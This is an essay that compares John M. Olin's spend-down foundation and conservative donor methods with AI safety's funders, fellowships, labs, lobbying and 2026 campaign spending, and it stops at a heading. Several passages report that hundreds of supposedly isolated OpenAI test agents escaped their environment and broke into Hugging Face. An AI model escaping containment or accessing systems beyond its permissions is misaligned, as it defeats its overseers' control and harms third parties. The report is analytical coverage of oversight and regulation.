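John M. Olin decided to spend his fortune defending free enterprise after armed students occupied the student union in 1969 at Cornell University, where he was a trustee. Henry Ford II's resignation convinced him that his own foundation would eventually fall under the influence of people who did not share his principles. Philanthropy Roundtable's *The Insider's Guide to Spend Down*, by the Olin foundation's director, James Piereson, explains that Olin therefore told his trustees to spend everything within their working lifetimes. Nearly all of them were business associates about a generation younger than he was, so the people who closed the foundation would have known him or worked with people who had.

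Olin died in 1982 and left the foundation about $50 million. Its assets doubled by 1986 as stocks rose, then fell to about $40 million by 1993 because of heavy spending. They grew by another $100 million when his widow died. In its later years the foundation gave away about $20 million a year, roughly a fifth of its assets. It had a small staff for its size, and Piereson ran it from 1985 until it closed in 2005. About half of its grants went to universities, including the law and economics programs. Much of the rest went to a few think tanks it trusted, including Heritage, the Hoover Institution, the Manhattan Institute and the American Enterprise Institute.

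About four years before the foundation closed, Piereson described its plan for doing so. The foundation would stop supporting groups that got less than 5 percent of their budget from it, since they could manage without it. A few especially effective groups would receive larger final grants, meant to last three to five years while they looked for other donors. The trustees moved all the investments into bonds so that a fall in the stock market could not stop them from keeping their promises. They also became reluctant to start new programs, which can take five or ten years to mature.

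All four think tanks still operate in 2026, and the Federalist Society, which Olin had supported almost from its start, became far more powerful after 2005. But these groups had other donors, so their survival is a weak test of the plan. The fate of small grantees would be a better test. The S. D. Bechtel, Jr. Foundation, which planned to close in 2020, thought rigorous research comparing such closures, including the views of grantees, would be very valuable.

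Closing a foundation also does not keep its grantees faithful to the donor's purpose. In 2023 Heritage's new edition of *Mandate for Leadership* included one chapter in favor of tariffs and another in favor of free trade. If the Olin Foundation had still been funding Heritage, it could have threatened to withhold its next grant.

### The arithmetic of spending down

Suppose a foundation has $100 million and earns 5 percent a year after inflation. If it pays out only what it earns, it can give $5 million a year for ever. If it plans to close after *n* years, it can give more:

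yearly payment = 100 × 0.05 ÷ (1 − 1.05⁻ⁿ)

The last column of the table adds a hypothetical 2 percent chance each year that the foundation permanently abandons its donor's purpose, after which its grants are worth nothing to the donor.

| Plan | Paid each year | Total paid | Present value with drift risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| For ever | $5.0 million | no limit | $70 million |
| 20 years | $8.0 million | $160 million | $84 million |
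| 10 years | $13.0 million | $130 million | $90 million |

Without the risk of drift, all three plans have a present value of $100 million, so closing creates no extra money. The permanent foundation pays less at first, but its total payments overtake those of the 20-year foundation in the 33rd year. With the risk, a payment due in *t* years is worth 0.98ᵗ times as much to the donor as it would be without it. This reduces the permanent foundation's value by $30 million and the ten-year foundation's by $10 million.

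Early money is worth more when a grant's benefits grow faster than investments do. Suppose a donor pays for ten professors in a new subject, and within ten years their students fill twenty other posts without further help. The number of posts has tripled, while a dollar invested at 5 percent has grown to $1.63. Early money is also worth more if an important decision is coming soon and will be hard to reverse, or if richer donors are likely to arrive later.

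A foundation that closes can no longer learn which grants work or respond when a policy window opens. Fleishman worries that if most donors choose to close their foundations, new organizations will have nowhere to go for their first grants. Spending early can also mean giving up large investment returns. Philanthropy Roundtable's *How spend-down can work for ideological giving* quotes Piereson as saying that Olin's investments consistently earned 12 to 18 percent. A dollar invested in 1982 at 12 percent a year would have become about $7.70 by 2000, or a little over $4 after inflation. Olin's early grants therefore had to do about four times as much good per dollar as grants in 2000 to be the better choice, unless the foundation would have drifted from its purpose in the meantime.

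### Rosenwald and Gates

Olin took the idea of closing within a generation from Julius Rosenwald, who ran the retailer Sears, Roebuck. Rosenwald required his fund to spend everything within 25 years of his death. He died in 1932, and the fund closed in 1948, well before the deadline. It is best known for helping to build about 5,000 schools for Black children in the South. It did most of this while Rosenwald was alive, so the schools are little evidence of whether the deadline protected his purpose. Soskis (2013), in *GiveWell Annotated Bibliography*, found the history that one of the fund's leading officials helped write too broad to be of much use for judging the fund's impact.

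The Gates Foundation (2025) is by far the largest to set a closing date. Under its charter, it would have closed 20 years after Bill Gates's death. In May 2025 he announced that it would instead close in 2045, the year he turns 90, after spending more than $200 billion. He cited the urgency of global health problems and the chance to give partners more certainty. He didn't mention mission drift, but the new date shortens or removes the period in which trustees would run the foundation without him.

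The Gates Foundation had about $86 billion in July 2025, and Observer's *Gates Foundation Plans to Boost Giving and Cut Staff* (2026) put Gates's own fortune at $104 billion. At a 5 percent real return, the combined $190 billion could pay out about $15 billion a year for 20 years, or about $300 billion in total, so his estimate of $200 billion looks cautious. The foundation budgeted $9 billion for 2026, its largest amount so far. It has begun cutting staff and plans to eliminate up to 500 of its 2,375 positions by 2030 to keep operating costs near 14 percent of the budget.

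### Conservative donors' methods

Admirers of Olin and similar foundations credit their habits as well as their aims. These foundations supported groups for many years and let them decide how to use the money. They relied on an experienced director's judgment of people and asked for few measurable results, much as the Horowitz report had recommended. Teles points out that the heads of the Olin, Bradley and Sarah Scaife foundations stayed for decades. He calls their method "spread betting" because they made small grants to many people and expected most to fail. They also introduced grantees to each other and gave advice. Linda Chavez, who founded a conservative think tank in the 1990s, told National Review (2005) that Piereson was the first person she called.

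Spreading grants across many groups makes it hard to tell a donor's good judgment from luck. Suppose a donor funds 40 new groups, each with a 5 percent chance of becoming important. On average two will succeed, and the chance of at least one success is 87 percent. A historian who studies only the successful groups may conclude that the donor was good at spotting talent, even if the donor chose all 40 at random.

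Henry Manne's attempts to build law and economics programs, described in an Urban Institute review of conservative giving to universities, offer a small comparison. At Rochester in the late 1960s, he had the support of the administration and much of the faculty but could not raise enough money. At Emory in the early 1980s, he had Olin's money but not the administration's support. Both attempts failed. At George Mason University, he had both donors and sympathetic administrators, and he transformed the law school. Long-term funding was apparently not enough without the university's support.

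### Applying the four checks

The timing fits the claim that these donors helped the conservative legal movement, since the Federalist Society's student founders were already getting to know officers at Olin, Bradley and Scaife in the summer of 1982. The timing fits less well with the claim that the donors helped change antitrust, because the Chicago scholars had published much of their criticism before Olin turned to politics.

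Comparisons provide little evidence that the habits were distinctively conservative. The Ford Foundation also gave young lawyers start-up money and introduced them to allies when it helped create the Natural Resources Defense Council. The regional conservative law firms of the 1970s mostly failed, even though their donors shared their politics.

Records show who received Olin's money, but many accounts of what it achieved come from insiders and admirers. The Open Society Foundations, for example, describe John J. Miller's history of the Olin foundation as authorized. Open Society, a liberal funder founded by George Soros, was interested enough in Olin's methods to invite Piereson to discuss them.

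The grantees may have succeeded in large part because Republican presidents needed conservative lawyers and some businesses wanted less regulation. Olin's donors and staff probably helped by choosing able people and supporting them for long enough. The deadline for spending the money almost certainly worked as Olin intended, because people who shared his views were still in charge when they spent it.

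## AI safety's own fellowships, institutes and laboratory staff

AI safety's donors have done much of what the Olin Foundation did for conservative lawyers and economists. They pay to train young people, introduce them to employers and support the groups that hire them. People worried about advanced AI also helped found several frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, which gives AI safety a route to influence that the earlier movements lacked.

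### Money from a few donors

Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, is the field's largest donor and gives mainly through Coefficient Giving. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) also names Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in two nonprofits to investigate: METR, which measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

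Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects new AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. His projection assumes that Anthropic and OpenAI will go public. Stan points out that independent scrutiny of the companies would then depend on their share prices. If those fell, the groups that examine the companies could lose funding. The donors already had a stake in Anthropic, since Tallinn led its first large funding round in 2021 and Moskovitz took part.

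### Training researchers

The best-known training program is MATS, a research fellowship that began in late 2021. Fellows spend 12 weeks in Berkeley or London working under an experienced researcher. MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security* lists a stipend of $1,250 a week for living costs and $2,000 a week for computing, plus housing and meals. The stipend and computing alone come to $39,000 per fellow, or about $4.7 million for a group of 120. In 2026 MATS began running three groups a year.

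The program has trained 527 people and reports that 80 percent of its alumni now work on AI safety or security. Some went to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and others to RAND, the British government's testing institute or Coefficient Giving itself. MATS says about a tenth have helped start organizations. One of these is Apollo Research, which Marius Hobbhahn, who runs it, says "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS".

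But applicants already wanted to work in the field, and many would have found another way in. Only 123 alumni answered a 2025 survey, and the MATS data carry a warning that the most engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to reply. Some alumni also do work that makes AI more powerful. In an earlier survey, two were working at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its general abilities.

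Better evidence may now be possible because MATS reviewed all applications centrally for the first time in summer 2026. Before then, each mentor's group chose its own fellows. If MATS keeps the scores, someone could compare applicants who barely got in with those who barely missed. The waiting list for Henry Manne's course allowed a similar comparison among judges.

No law or regulation can be clearly traced to MATS. One alumnus, Thomas Larsen, founded the Center for AI Policy, which drafted a licensing law for advanced AI, but Congress passed nothing like it.

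### Fellows in Washington

The Horizon Fellowship pays people with technical knowledge to work for one or two years in Congress, the executive branch or a think tank. It has more than 100 fellows and alumni, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, Horizon's founder said that fellows and their hosts decide what to work on. Early subjects ranged from checking AI tools for fairness to biotechnology research in Russia.

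Feedbagel's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* summarizes a 2023 press investigation, which found that the three senators leading Chuck Schumer's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing AI companies, also had a fellow, who had come directly from OpenAI. Three years later, Congress had not passed a licensing law or any other general law on AI safety.

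In August 2025 Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over foreign ones in buying advanced chips. The Senate included it in its annual defense bill, but Congress dropped it from the final version. The Washington Examiner asked Banks's office whether the fellow had shaped the bill, but the office did not answer (*Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*). The fellow may have helped draft it, but Banks had enough reason to introduce it anyway. He already wanted to keep chips from China, and the bill had the support of Amazon and Microsoft, which would have been among the customers served first.

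TechCongress (2026) is a smaller program with a broader subject. Sixteen technologists arrived in January 2026 for three weeks of training, and TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 who took up posts. Fellows go in equal numbers to Democratic and Republican offices, where they write memos and prepare hearings on subjects from data privacy to export controls. Former fellows worked on an algorithmic accountability bill for Senator Ron Wyden and a national privacy bill for a House committee, but neither bill became law.

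RAND has the best-documented result of any think tank in the field. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had helped draft the reporting requirements in President Biden's October executive order on AI. The order made companies tell the government when they trained very powerful models and share the results of safety tests. Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had recently worked in Biden's White House, so officials might have consulted him even without the grants. His role later made him a target. Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* had the word "doomsayer" in its headline.

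### Government testing institutes

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and both later dropped "safety" from the name. The British one is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Governments pay for the institutes' staff and computing, and companies let the institutes test models before release. The British institute depends on the companies' cooperation and cannot block a release. Joseph Bloom, a MATS alumnus, heads its work on model transparency.

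The American government became much more interested in testing in spring 2026. Anthropic had built a model called Mythos that was extremely good at finding security flaws, and withheld it from the public. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that by May the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful models. Mythos seems to have influenced the government more than anything the institutes had published.

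CAISI still affected what legislators could propose. A draft federal bill, described that June in Axios' *AI+ Government*, would have required large developers to report critical safety incidents to CAISI. If CAISI had not existed, legislators would have had to create an agency or give the job to one with less AI experience.

### Laboratories built partly from safety concerns

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned since the 2000s that AI could wipe out humanity. Campos and Schiff recount in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that he introduced the founders of DeepMind to his main donor, Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first investor. Elon Musk helped start OpenAI in 2015 because he thought AI threatened humanity. A group that left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021, and Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist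 who later went to prison for fraud, was an early investor.

The founders believed that people who understood the dangers should control the technology. An Economist leader, reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, grants that to some degree they now do. But it argues that the founders probably sped AI up by creating more laboratories, and so more competition. Nobody knows by how much, because large technology companies would have built powerful models eventually. Even a year or two would be a serious loss for a movement that wants more time.

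Safety staff inside AI companies have influenced policy mainly by writing rules that legislators later copied. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that listed dangerous abilities a model might acquire and the safeguards the company would need before developing it further. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies. In 2025 California passed a law requiring large developers to publish such a policy and follow it. The companies found the requirement harder to oppose because they had already shown it was practical.

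Anthropic had also promised in 2023 to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. It removed that pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A reasonable argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may only let less careful ones get ahead. But the promise no longer applies when the race is close, which is when laboratories are most tempted to cut corners.

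This differs from the drift that worried John M. Olin, because Anthropic's founders were still in charge when competition led them to change the policy. Written pledges are also an imperfect guide to what companies do. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of a new model that looked too dangerous in tests.

### Employees who speak out or leave

Staff can also publicly pressure their employers. On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of all the leading American laboratories published "Pacing the Frontier", the letter asking the government to help control the pace of automated AI research. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize it, according to The Stanford Review.

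In September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic and wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". His post received more than 100 million views, according to The Standard. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it.

Members of Congress noticed the letter and the resignation. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used to struggle to get their attention. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by thezvi, quotes his account of a meeting planned with one representative that at least five others joined. But Representative Ted Lieu introduced the first bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, on July 23, before both the letter and the resignation, and cited the Hugging Face attack. The employees therefore did not prompt that bill,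 though they probably kept legislators interested after the first news coverage faded.

Most laboratory staff say little in public. The same blogger, who shares many of their fears, says companies discourage employees from discussing the risk of extinction, partly through social pressure and sometimes by withholding permission. People who want to speak freely often have to resign, and so lose their influence inside the company.

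### What has lasted

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. He soon told officials to end the measures that depended on it. The reporting rules that RAND had helped draft ended with the order.

Trump then partly reversed course. In June 2026 he issued an executive order on AI security and a national security memorandum. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) interprets both as signs of a more cautious approach, but another president could cancel them just as easily. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) calls the administration's approach a "shadow AI policy" because officials intervene case by case without clear rules. This leaves companies unable to plan around the policy and safety groups unable to hold anyone to it.

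State laws have been harder to undo. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 but signed a narrower one in September 2025. The law requires the largest developers to publish their frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and it protects employees who report dangers. Encode, which later helped with the employees' letter, was one of the bill's official sponsors. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

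Congress could override both laws with a single federal law. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Ryan Baasch, an official at the National Economic Council, has been pushing for one. Leading the Future, a well-funded political group, is backing some candidates who also want such a law.

The White House accord of September 29, 2026, is weaker than either state law because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump and six technology executives signed it. Business Standard's *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" and to ensure their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Trump had called AI warnings a hoax, but by signing he committed to outside checks, an idea that safety groups had promoted for years.

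### The charge of a coordinated network

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's chief AI adviser until early 2026, has attacked these groups for longer than almost anyone else in the administration. In October 2025 he clashed with Jack Clark, a founder of Anthropic, over Clark's essay urging people to take the dangers of AI seriously (Axios' *New AI battle* (2025)). Amodei replied by listing ways Anthropic had supported the president, including by praising his AI plan, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

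The attacks grew much harsher after Amodei's essay. Sacks called the groups tied to effective altruism a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not Effective Altruism". In a memo, the White House accused the movement of having a globalist, cult-like ideology and of preferring "shrimp over families", a reference to some members' concern for animals. Trump suggested that people who warned about AI were working for someone hostile to the United States, as Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) recounts.

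Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reported that Anthropic's allies back several organizations that warn about AI. The Stanford Review, a student newspaper that Peter Thiel cofounded, made the most detailed case for such connections, claiming that effective altruists planned the public alarm over the Hugging Face attack in advance.

Many of the ties it lists are real. Holden Karnofsky, who once led Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the attack for METR, used to work at Coefficient Giving. Her husband, Paul Christiano, founded the organization that METR grew out of and once shared a home with Dario Amodei. These relationships give outsiders a fair reason to ask how independent METR is from Anthropic, even if METR's findings are accurate.

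These ties are poor evidence of a plot, because ties are easy to find in a small field, as they are in Slobodian's history of the Mont Pelerin Society. Nobody has shown that effective altruists arranged for OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. The Review's best evidence of coordination is that The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his resignation. He must have arranged the interview in advance, but people who leave companies in protest often do. The Review also says Tallinn founded and leads the Future of Life Institute, one of Encode's funders, but he was only one of its five founders.

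Another accusation is that the large laboratories want regulation because smaller rivals could not afford to comply. Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* calls this an attempt to create a cartel. But California's main requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which exempts most start-ups. The theory also fits badly with the $25 million that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave to Leading the Future, which opposes strict rules. The theory is more plausible for Anthropic, which has supported regulation and could afford compliance more easily than its next-largest competitors.

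Effective altruists answered that critics had misunderstood them. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, conceded to AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misread (*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, Khaleej Times, 2026). He said the movement had given far more money to global health than to AI. Peter Singer, whose ideas helped inspire the movement, makes a similar defense in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*.

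The charity evaluator GiveWell, founded in 2007 before effective altruism had a name, estimates that donations to the groups it recommends will save more than 340,000 lives. That estimate is a good answer to people who call the whole movement a cult, but it doesn't address METR's independence. On the left, The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* objects that the philosophy helps very rich people justify their wealth and power.

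The Federalist Society's critics can find out who belongs to it, because judicial nominees report their memberships to the Senate. Effective altruism has no leader or membership list, and Amodei says he is not part of it. Without formal membership, people can distance themselves when the label becomes a liability, but reporters have to guess who belongs, and their guesses are hard to disprove.

The attack has already affected who checks the laboratories. Sacks wrote in September that METR was too close to Anthropic to count as independent, and later said that professional auditors, not nonprofits, should oversee AI. Soon after his September post, Anthropic announced plans for an outside evaluation team with the consulting firm Accenture, according to World Journal's *川普盟友將提出AI危險警告的倡議聲音 變得邊緣化*. In October Trump put Sacks on his new Super Intelligence Force. Brad Carson, a founder of the advocacy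 group Americans for Responsible Innovation, accused Trump's allies of trying to smear anyone who wants meaningful regulation, and said the public was on his side. The administration has accepted outside audits while trying to stop the people who proposed them from carrying them out. Large consulting firms have more staff than METR, but they have less experience testing advanced models and may hope to sell other services to the companies they audit.

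## AI safety's turn to voters and campaign money

Fellowships, institutes and laboratory staff try to influence officials directly. Before 2023, hardly anyone in AI safety tried to organize voters. By November 2026, groups that wanted stricter AI rules had spent tens of millions of dollars on congressional elections, and people in the field still disagreed about whether AI safety should become a mass movement.

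### The case for a movement

Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* gives arguments for and against one. Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest, complained that most AI safety advocacy had been "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". The insiders' successes have not lasted well. President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI without political consequences, and the European Union has delayed parts of its AI Act.

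Cathy Rogers, who cowrote Social Change Lab's report, recommends copying the climate movement's variety of tactics. Some climate groups try to change public opinion, while others run local campaigns, buy shares in energy companies to press them from within, or elect candidates. Even unpopular protesters can help. Most of the British public disliked Insulate Britain's road blockades, but Social Change Lab credits them with drawing attention to home insulation, which helped more moderate groups win policy changes.

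Rogers adds that violence can discredit a whole movement. She also says that climate groups stay together because they all want to slow global warming, but she isn't sure that screenwriters, neighbors of data centers and people who fear extinction could agree on a single aim.

PauseAI, which wants a halt to the development of more powerful AI, accepts anyone who supports its proposals, whatever their reasons. Its protests have been small. Holly Elmore, who runs the American group, said people who understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". The head of the British group takes hope from the campaign against slavery, but that campaign took 20 years to end the British slave trade, and many AI activists think they have much less time.

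### Leicht's objections

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), the policy writer Anton Leicht argued that a movement would do more harm than good. His first objection is that useful policies change too quickly for a movement to keep up. People join a movement for a general idea and a specific demand, and they feel betrayed if its leaders drop the demand. A movement formed around stopping AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would have had an unworkable demand two years later. Road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can count deaths, but AI safety campaigners would find it harder to change demands because nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction.

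He also expected other causes to take over. Most recruits would join because they feared for their jobs, cared about the environment or disliked technology companies, and those subjects are easier to campaign on than losing control of AI.

His third objection is that legislators may dismiss protesters organized with donors' money, and may then dismiss people who would have objected anyway. Legislators care about 5,000 protesters mainly as a sign of what many more voters think. Leicht also feared that the public would blame researchers for activists' worst behavior. Late in 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that authorities linked to a member of the group Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence.

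Leicht preferred small groups with a particular constituency, such as Encode, which combined youth advocacy with laws against sexual images of children.

### The 2025 vote on state AI laws

In the summer of 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for up to ten years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this moratorium from a budget bill. Leicht credits voters' opposition, which Senator Marsha Blackburn and the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon expressed most loudly. He thinks the opposition worked because senators believed it was genuine. PauseAI also campaigned against the moratorium, but Leicht says its contribution was tiny compared with Bannon's.

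The vote supports Social Change Lab's view that public pressure can defeat the industry, and Leicht's view that AI safety groups did not need to create that pressure. But senators opposed the moratorium less strongly than the 99 votes suggest. Ted Cruz, its main champion, voted to remove it once he knew he had lost. Many governors and state attorneys general had also objected because they wanted to keep their power to regulate.

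### A break-in and a resignation

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that September attracted far more attention than any protest. METR later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had taken part in the attack. Legislators now had an actual case of AI systems escaping control, with a known cause.

Dossier quotes Coxon's warning that those who develop AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The blogger thezvi calls Coxon's resignation the tipping point, citing the Democratic pollster David Shor, who found that AI's importance to voters had grown as much in one week as in the previous year. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also called for slower development that same week, so the figures cannot be used to isolate Coxon's effect.

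*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, had laid some of the groundwork earlier. Representative Greg Casar, who leads the House progressives, had already come to fear extinction from AI after reading it. Leicht had cited the book's title as a sign of how crude a popular campaign would be.

A Senate subcommittee then held a hearing on "rogue AI", with witnesses from METR and Apollo Research. One viewer reported that senators of both parties wanted new laws and stricter liability for developers. One senator asked whether Congress should ban AI systems from improving themselves.

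### Support and salience

Polls measure both support, which is how many people favor a policy, and salience, which is how much they care about it compared with other issues. The two are easy to confuse. Suppose 80 of 100 voters favor strict AI rules and 20 oppose them, but only one supporter and three opponents would change their vote over the issue. A candidate who supports strict rules would then gain one vote and lose three.

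Support for rules was high well before the events of 2026. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) cites a Gallup poll in which 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security, even if companies then had to develop AI "more slowly". The question usefully makes respondents consider a drawback of rules, but it combines two subjects, so someone worried only about stolen personal data would give the same answer as someone worried about extinction.

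In a Politico poll from September 2026, 63 percent thought AI had the potential to "destroy humanity", according to PJ Media's *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026). A person could agree while thinking the chance is tiny. Shor asked how likely it was that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and 64 percent chose "very" or "somewhat" likely.

Salience was much lower. Even after the September surge, AI ranked 22nd of 39 issues in Shor's data, about level with crime. In a New York Times/Siena survey, AI and data centers ranked 19th, according to The Blaze's *Don't be fooled by Bernie Sanders* (2026).

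The exit polls seem to suggest the opposite. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 23 percent of voters in an NBC poll called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent a "major" factor. But voters can call many issues major, and more of them cited the economy, corruption and the state of democracy. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, conclude that AI's effect on the congressional results is unclear, although they work for a group that wants more regulation.

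### Two networks of donors

Leading the Future began in August 2025 as a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot give money to candidates or coordinate with them. It wants one federal law with light requirements to replace state AI laws. Its model was Fairshake, a group that spent heavily in 2024 against candidates who were skeptical of cryptocurrency. *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) reports that a former Fairshake adviser helps run Leading the Future.

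The Leading the Future network said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, a figure that covers more than its main committee. That committee reported $50.3 million to the Federal Election Commission, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz eventually gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million together.

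Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, started Public First to support candidates who want stricter AI rules. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the group's nonprofit arm (Anthropic, 2026). Reuters reported that the money would back candidates. But when Anthropic gave another $20 million in July, it said neither gift could be used to influence an election. The gifts could still help the network's campaigns indirectly by paying for other work, which would free up more of its other money for elections.

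This restriction led to a complaint about secrecy. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. Super PACs must name their donors, but nonprofits like Public First Action need not. Anthropic's money could not be used for elections, so the $5.5 million must have come from other donors, whom the group would not name. Leading the Future named all the donors to its super PACs, though it also funded a nonprofit that could keep its donors secret. The complaint is awkward for Public First, which lists transparency as its top AI policy issue. It is also credible because Transformer's main donor is Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety.

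Laboratory employees also gave directly to candidates. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted more than $880,000 from Anthropic employees and more than $300,000 from OpenAI employees by the end of March 2026. One person can give a candidate at most $7,000 across a primary and a general election, but the candidate decides how to spend it. Anthropic employees gave the most to Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, and Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety law.

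### The defeat of Alex Bores

The two networks fought their most expensive contest in June 2026, when Bores ran in a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

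In one ad, Leading the Future said groups funded by "convicted felon Sam Bankman-Fried" were backing Bores. Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* calls this false. Some of Bores's donors had ties to effective altruism, a movement Bankman-Fried had also supported. Leicht had expected opponents to use protesters to discredit the experts, but Leading the Future used donors instead, as the White House later did when it attacked effective altruism.

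Beating Bores did little to change the district's position on AI, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores's defeat may have frightened legislators elsewhere, but it brought Public First more money. On June 30 Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, and attributed the surge to anger at the industry's spending (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). Brockman dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected.

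### The November results

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) gives these totals for the two networks, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | at least $54 million | over $63 million |
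| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41 | 10 |

Leading the Future has the better record mostly because it backed candidates who were likely to win. In March it spent $747,550 supporting Chris Gober in a Texas Republican primary that he won without a runoff, while all three of Public First's candidates in the state went to runoffs (Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us*). Backing likely winners can earn a group their gratitude and make it look powerful, but they would probably have won without its help.

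According to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), Leading the Future entered three competitive races in the general election and lost them all. It spent most on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, a Republican in a state Trump won by 18 points in 2024. Press reports put the amount at up to $4.8 million.

Public First supported candidates of both parties, which allows a rough comparison. The Democrats it backed won, including Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel, who had helped write Colorado's AI law. Most of the Republicans it backed lost, though Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. If the network's money had been decisive, it should have helped both groups. The national swing to the Democrats explains the results better than the money does.

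Two newer groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, campaigned against ten candidates they considered too close to the AI industry, and all ten lost. Nine were Republicans in a Democratic year, so Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the swing toward Democrats. That swing cannot explain the defeat of the tenth, Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat. Guardrails Alliance had also spent $300,000 to support his challenger, but one race is weak evidence that the money affected the results.

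Campaign money did not always secure a candidate's agreement either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then endorsed state AI rules that its donors opposed.

### Whether other causes took over

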